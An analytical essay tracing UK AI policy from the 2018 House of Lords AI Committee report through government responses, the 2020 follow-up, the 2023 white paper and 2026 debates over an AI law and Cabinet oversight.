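The government's Industrial Strategy promised to put the UK "at the forefront of the AI and data revolution". The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence thought vague talk of leading the world was unrealistic, because Britain could not match American and Chinese spending. The chip maker Nvidia pointed out that the government of just one Chinese city, Tianjin, had announced a $5 billion investment. Microsoft said China and India had each produced 300,000 computer science graduates in one year, compared with 7,000 in the UK. Jérôme Pesenti, co-author of the Hall-Pesenti Review, told the committee that a country of Britain's size would not be the best at everything in AI.

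Other countries had responded by specialising. Germany concentrated on AI for manufacturing, and Canada on winning back researchers from the United States. The committee proposed that Britain specialise in ethics. It thought the United States was unlikely to do so, because the administration seemed uninterested and a few companies dominated the industry. China showed little interest in limiting the state's intrusive uses of AI. Britain had strong universities in both computing and the humanities, leading law firms, a financial technology industry where ethical AI could be tested, and the BBC.

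These strengths would help Britain write good principles, but they would not make an American or Chinese company follow them. ORBIT warned that the largest technology companies could easily move to another jurisdiction, so Britain would have to work with other countries, starting with the EU. The committee accepted that British decisions would have little effect if the rest of the world took a different approach.

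The 2018 report asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies of all sizes, academics and civil society would take part "on as equal a footing as possible" and develop a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI.

Britain hosted an international summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. The government's stated aim was for countries to agree on the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to cooperate on safety measures and research. This was narrower than the framework the committee proposed in 2018, which dealt with ethics in general, including fairness and privacy, and would also have applied to lending software and medical diagnosis. The committee had largely set aside the general-purpose systems that the summit concentrated on.

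The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration at the later summit, which gives some support to the committee's belief that Britain could bring rivals together. But the summit is not evidence that the government had adopted the 2018 proposal.

### The reply of June 2018

The science minister, Sam Gyimah, and the digital minister, Margot James, sent Lord Clement-Jones the government's response on 27 June 2018. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018) said they were "reassured" that the committee's findings and recommendations were in line with the government's own work. This was partly true. Many of the 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations welcomed existing policies or described a problem without asking for anything specific, so ministers could agree with them without changing policy.

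The government and the committee agreed most clearly on regulation, where the committee had advised against legislating. The government promised a ministerial working group to look for areas where rules needed to adapt. On money for regulators, it pointed to £9 million for the CDEI and to the £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which regulators could apply to between 2018 and 2020 for new approaches to emerging technologies. The committee had in mind something closer to a lasting budget for the ICO to investigate complaints about AI, which the fund would not provide. In its response, the government did not say whether ministers would consult the National Audit Office.

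The government rejected some recommendations outright, including those on the definition of autonomous weapons and on the school curriculum. It also rejected the committee's proposal to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund at the British Business Bank for smaller AI companies, so that they could expand without looking for investors abroad. Ministers replied that the fund did not favour any sector and that it was up to investment funds to submit proposals.

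This refusal was reasonable. In the November debate, Viscount Chandos recalled evidence from the investment firm MMC Ventures that only a tenth of the companies it considered were pure AI developers, while the rest applied AI to something else. A reserved fund open to all of them would hardly be specialist. It would also give companies a reason to call ordinary software AI, which is the reverse of Fishenden's problem.

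Six other items dealt with the national framework, the responsible Cabinet minister, the roles of the new bodies and the future of the Alan Turing Institute. The government discussed only the Institute in its reply to all six. When asked for annual reports to Parliament, ministers said that AI policy would follow the Industrial Strategy's normal reporting arrangements, which might change.

Ministers did not mention a summit in their response to the proposal for one. They instead described the new AI bodies and the AI Sector Deal, a package of support worth up to £0.95 billion from government, industry and universities. They said £603 million of this was new money and £342 million came from existing budgets, but elsewhere in the same document they gave the figures as £525 million and £421 million.

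Ministers gave a single general answer to nine items involving the CDEI, including the AI code, guidance on intelligibility, the search for gaps in regulation and a say for people whose data was held in data trusts. Another of the nine asked for the ICO to have powers to review major agreements under which public bodies supply data. The CDEI was an advisory centre and could not grant those powers, so the request needed a specific answer from ministers, which they did not give.

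### The debate of 19 November 2018

That omission looked more serious in the week before the Lords debated the report, when the public learned that Google was taking over the health business of DeepMind, the company involved in the Royal Free affair. According to Hansard, Lord Hollick recalled being told on the committee's visit to DeepMind that Google had committed to leaving the health business within DeepMind and in London. He wanted the ICO to have the resources to oversee such agreements. Several peers asked the minister, Lord Henley, about the takeover, but he mentioned DeepMind only as one of the big names based in Britain.

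Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard". He welcomed progress on the CDEI, which had a chair and was starting to study bias and the targeting of messages at individuals. He was less satisfied with the Sector Deal, which he considered only a start towards a national policy framework, and he asked whether the CDEI would have enough resources.

Several peers raised the question of who was in charge. Lord Suri wanted a dedicated minister. Lord Janvrin said it had to be clear who was driving policy, in the Cabinet and below it. Lord Stevenson, speaking for Labour, could not work out from the government's response how the bodies fitted together, and complained that ministers broadly accepted the report's principles but had taken very few actions to deliver them. Lord Henley listed what the different bodies and departments were doing but did not name a minister with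 overall responsibility.

Baroness Kidron, who was not on the committee, supported its case for relying on existing law but wanted to know exactly which laws applied. Another minister had already confirmed that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covered AI. Kidron asked Henley to confirm the same for the Equality Act 2010 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and he did not reply. The Acts may still have applied, but businesses and consumers needed to know, especially if Parliament was not going to pass a new law.

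Henley compared AI to the early motor car. Governments had once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car, and dropped the rule when they saw it was holding the industry back. The comparison is a fair warning against clumsy rules but a weaker argument against regulation in general, since drivers today need licences and insurance. Henley did accept that someone should look for gaps in the existing rules, and said this would be a core part of the CDEI's work.

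He gave the government's response to the committee "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more. That is generous, because the government readily accepted the advice not to legislate but left regulators' long-term funding, ministerial responsibility and annual reporting unsettled. The committee had relied on all three to make existing regulation work.

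## The 2020 follow-up and what became of the recommendations

The Liaison Committee examined what ministers had done about these gaps. Until then it had followed up the work of temporary committees by writing to ministers. According to a House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, its chair, Lord McFall, told witnesses that a review of the Lords committees had recommended a new procedure with public hearings. The AI inquiry was the first to be followed up this way, and UK Parliament lists two more follow-ups in the same session, on political polling and financial exclusion.

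### One morning of evidence

UK Parliament called the follow-up a "one-off evidence session". Nine witnesses appeared in three panels on 14 October 2020, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions document* (2020). Wendy Hall, Michael Wooldridge and the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind discussed the present and likely effects of AI. Simon McDougall of the ICO, Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, discussed ethics and regulation. Two ministers, Amanda Solloway and Caroline Dinenage, and an official then answered for the government. Lord Clement-Jones and four other former members of the AI Committee joined the hearing.

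This was far less evidence than the AI Committee had gathered. Five of the nine witnesses held posts in government or public bodies, and none came from a company that sold AI, a trade union or a sector regulator. One morning of evidence was enough to establish whether ministers had set up a body or filled a post, but not whether AI treated patients or job applicants any better than in 2018. The follow-up's findings about the machinery of government therefore deserve more weight than those about AI's effects.

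### From deciding the ethics to building them in

The Liaison Committee published *No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020 as HL Paper 196. The committee mainly argued that people now agreed AI should be ethical, and that the government should move from deciding what the ethical principles were to working out how to "instil" them in AI systems (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020).

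The committee asked the CDEI for national standards in two frameworks, one for developing AI and one for using it, because the risks differ at each stage. Unlike a principle such as fairness, a standard sets out what a developer must do, so others can check that it was done. For software that screens job applications, a standard might require testing before sale to see whether it rejects equally qualified men and women at different rates. The employer would then have to keep checking the results, because software that passes with one group of applicants may fail with another.

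These standards replaced the voluntary AI code. By 2020 many companies had written their own codes, and the Liaison Committee warned that self-regulation alone might not be uniform or enforceable, according to the law firm CMS. But the committee's recommendation included no penalty for ignoring the national standards, so it changed less than the warning implied.

There was also less consensus on ethics than the committee suggested. Almost everyone wants hiring software to be fair, but some would test this by comparing rejection rates between groups, and others by comparing how often the software is wrong about each group. A system often cannot pass both tests, so whoever writes the standard has to choose between them. Many such choices had not yet been made, though drafting standards would at least have forced the CDEI to make them.

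### What the committee found

The committee thought the public could no longer be left to learn about AI passively, and told the government to explain how it used people's data. The pandemic had increased reliance on technology. The law firm Stevens & Bolton noted that public services were also using more AI, including facial recognition in some police forces. Dinenage said that the public was deeply suspicious of some parts of AI, and pointed to an AI Council group working on "getting the narrative about AI right". In a government survey that year, 28% of people felt positive about AI, 20% felt negative and 44% felt neither, which suggests that more people lacked a firm view than felt negative. People without a firm view probably need facts about their data more than a better narrative.

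The committee found "no clear sense" of how AI would affect jobs, a fair conclusion from so little evidence. It asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk and the skills they lacked, and it wanted a national scheme to train people to work alongside AI. About 10% of adults did not use the internet in 2018, so some would need more basic help first.

Neither committee supported a general AI law. The 2018 report called such a law "inappropriate", which suggests that it would be unwise. The Liaison Committee wrote in 2020 that the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation", which suggests that it would not work (paragraph 60, reprinted in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). CMS found it unclear what evidence supported the Liaison Committee's conclusion. The committee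 had also worried about gaps in the law on facial recognition, which no single sector regulator could close because police forces, shops and schools can all use the technology.

The 2020 report focused more than the 2018 report on whether regulators understood AI. It recommended that the ICO develop a training course for other regulators by July 2021, with help from the CDEI, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute. The Office for AI would monitor how many regulators took it up.

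Coordination had been a weakness since 2017. The government announced the AI Council that year but did not name its members until May 2019, and the committee could not find out why. The 2018 report had called for a named minister, but the Liaison Committee asked for a Cabinet committee. This would begin by commissioning a five-year AI strategy and would consider whether the existing bodies were sufficient. The Liaison Committee also wanted a Chief Data Officer to promote AI and the safe use of public data across public services. The government had listed that appointment among its priorities in 2017 but had taken no steps to recruit anyone.

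### The reply of February 2021

Dinenage and Solloway, who had both given evidence, signed the UK government reply of 22 February 2021.

| What the Liaison Committee wanted | What ministers answered |
|---|---|
| Faster work on data trusts | They pointed to pilots by the Open Data Institute, legal work by the AI Council and a £2.6 million project on sharing data to detect online harms. |
| National ethical standards from the CDEI | They cited existing guidance for the public sector and said they were still considering the CDEI's future functions. |
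| A scheme to train people to work alongside AI | They listed general skills programmes, including the £2.5 billion National Skills Fund, and courses for AI specialists. |
| An ICO training course by July 2021 | They referred the idea to a group of 32 regulators and other organisations. A course might follow, but they gave no date. |
| A Cabinet committee and a five-year strategy | They said several departments shared responsibility for AI, and that they were considering a national strategy. |
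| A Chief Data Officer | They named three people to lead the government's digital work, none with that title. |
| A definition of autonomous weapons in line with allies' | They had accepted NATO's general definition of "autonomous" but had no working definition for weapons. |
| Immigration rules that welcome researchers | They cited the Global Talent visa, which has no cap on numbers. |

The law firm Slaughter and May called the reply non-committal, which was fair. Ministers answered the requests for standards and for training with the same statement about the CDEI's future. The functions they had in mind for it were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not setting standards.

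Ministers quoted a World Economic Forum estimate that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide by 2022 and create 133 million. The committee had asked which industries employed the people whose jobs would disappear, but ministers did not promise to find out. Parts of the reply were also out of date. Ministers wrote on 22 February 2021 that the new visa "will open on 20 February", but it had opened a year earlier.

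The request for a strategy was more successful. The government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021, covering ten years instead of the requested five. It aimed to invest in the long-term needs of AI research and industry, spread the benefits across sectors and regions, and get the governance of AI right. It left the choice of a regulatory system to a later white paper.

### The debate of May 2022

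Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords on 25 May 2022 that the evidence of success was "clearly mixed", according to Hansard (2022). He thought the strategy's objectives were "absolutely spot on" and praised the ICO and three other regulators for building expertise in auditing algorithms. But he saw too little progress on data trusts and doubted that the government's work on skills matched the scale of the problem. The public sector had new guidance on automated decisions but no apparent means to enforce it.

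He had also begun to move away from a purely sectoral approach. He said "some horizontality" was needed, meaning rules that applied across government, business and society, especially for accountability and transparency. Lord Evans, whose Committee on Standards in Public Life had studied AI in public services, still preferred to leave most regulation to sector regulators.

The Bishop of Oxford, who had first suggested the AI Committee's principles, recalled that there were originally ten. He thought the government was weakest on the right to an education.

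Lord Browne argued against presuming that autonomous weapons work correctly, citing a case that did not involve AI. From 1999, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence to the contrary. This made it easier for the Post Office to win convictions of sub-postmasters using data from its faulty Horizon accounting system, and it prosecuted more than 900. The case also bears on the committees' trust in existing law, because it shows that an old rule can apply to new technology and still produce terrible results.

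Lord Parkinson, the minister, promised the white paper later that year and said the government was considering whether it needed principles that applied to every sector.

### What happened to the three bodies

None of the three bodies survives under its original name. The AI Council closed in 2023. In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also absorbed the Office for AI.

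The government had planned to give the CDEI a statutory basis, and the Liaison Committee urged it to, but it never did, so ministers could reorganise the Centre without asking Parliament. In June 2026 Lord Tarassenko raised a similar concern about the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models. He told the Lords that a future government could shut it "overnight", and said he had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body (Hansard, 2026). The institute had tested more than 30 models by then. Its work centres on dangerous capabilities and the safety of advanced models, whereas the CDEI's remit had extended to everyday questions such as bias in hiring.

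### The white paper and Lord Holmes's bills

The white paper appeared in March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government kept the AI Committee's principle of intelligibility and fairness almost intact, though the word "appropriate" allows systems whose decisions cannot be explained. The committee would have barred such systems from decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life. The government had no separate principle on the common good, education or data rights, and its safety requirement is looser than the committee's ban on giving AI autonomous power to hurt or deceive people.

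The government added two principles that the Lords had left out: somebody must answer for what a system does, and people must be able to challenge a harmful decision. These principles would help a rejected job applicant more than a promise about the common good, provided that somebody enforces them.

The government chose not to legislate at first, so nobody had a new legal duty. Regulators would use their existing powers, with support from a central team. Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK told a Lords committee that this was proportionate, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In 2024 a Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, called for faster funding of the central team. It also recommended that some regulators have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

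Lord Holmes, a member of the AI Committee, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have written the white paper's principles into statute and created an AI Authority to look for gaps between regulators. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament closed for the general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. His *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) explains that the Authority would also monitor how well the whole framework worked. The bill had not become law when a new session began in May 2026.

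In June 2026 Holmes asked ministers to assess the case for a law covering every sector. He told the Lords that AI was rejecting young people for jobs without their knowledge, and asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, what happened in a field with "no competent regulator". She had already said that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, because sector regulators understand the risks, but this did not address fields such as recruitment, which have no such regulator.

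### An AI law in 2026

In the 2024 King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the Labour government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The 2026 speech contained no AI bill, but it announced a bill to let companies test new products under relaxed rules.

Lord Clement-Jones called this "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" in the June debate. He said the existing frameworks were insufficient and asked why ministers would not introduce a cross-sector one. He cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) records that he had spoken in January as a signatory of the AI Red Lines initiative, a campaign for international limits on the most dangerous AI. He had proposed a voluntary code as committee chairman in 2018 but now wanted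 binding rules, a change his committee's report had allowed for.

Ministers' position shifted during the autumn. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties in proportion to risk. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In October he went further in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026)). He said in the same speech that the prime minister had given him a seat at the Cabinet table, so AI now had a minister there, as the 2018 committee had wanted. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese (2026)), the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

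That month ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish companies that refused. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The powers are substantial, but they concern the security of essential services and would not help someone unfairly rejected for a job by software.

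On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Lords had asked for a Cabinet committee almost six years earlier. Burnham's main concern was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, whereas the Lords had focused on everyday systems. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, for the G20 group of large economies to agree in November 2027.

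Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government had no timetable for the bill. Ten days earlier, it had responded to the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as the Lords had advised in 2018 and 2020.

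A week after Burnham's announcement, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Smith cites some evidence for the worry about access. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the gap suggests that such a law might reduce access somewhat, but not that it would cut a country off.

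Reynolds's argument also applies mainly to laws on the companies that build the models. A law could instead require British employers to tell applicants when software has rejected them and to let them challenge the decision. Such a law would give an American developer little reason to withhold its model. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister who opposes a single AI regulator, said in the June debate that he would support a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles.
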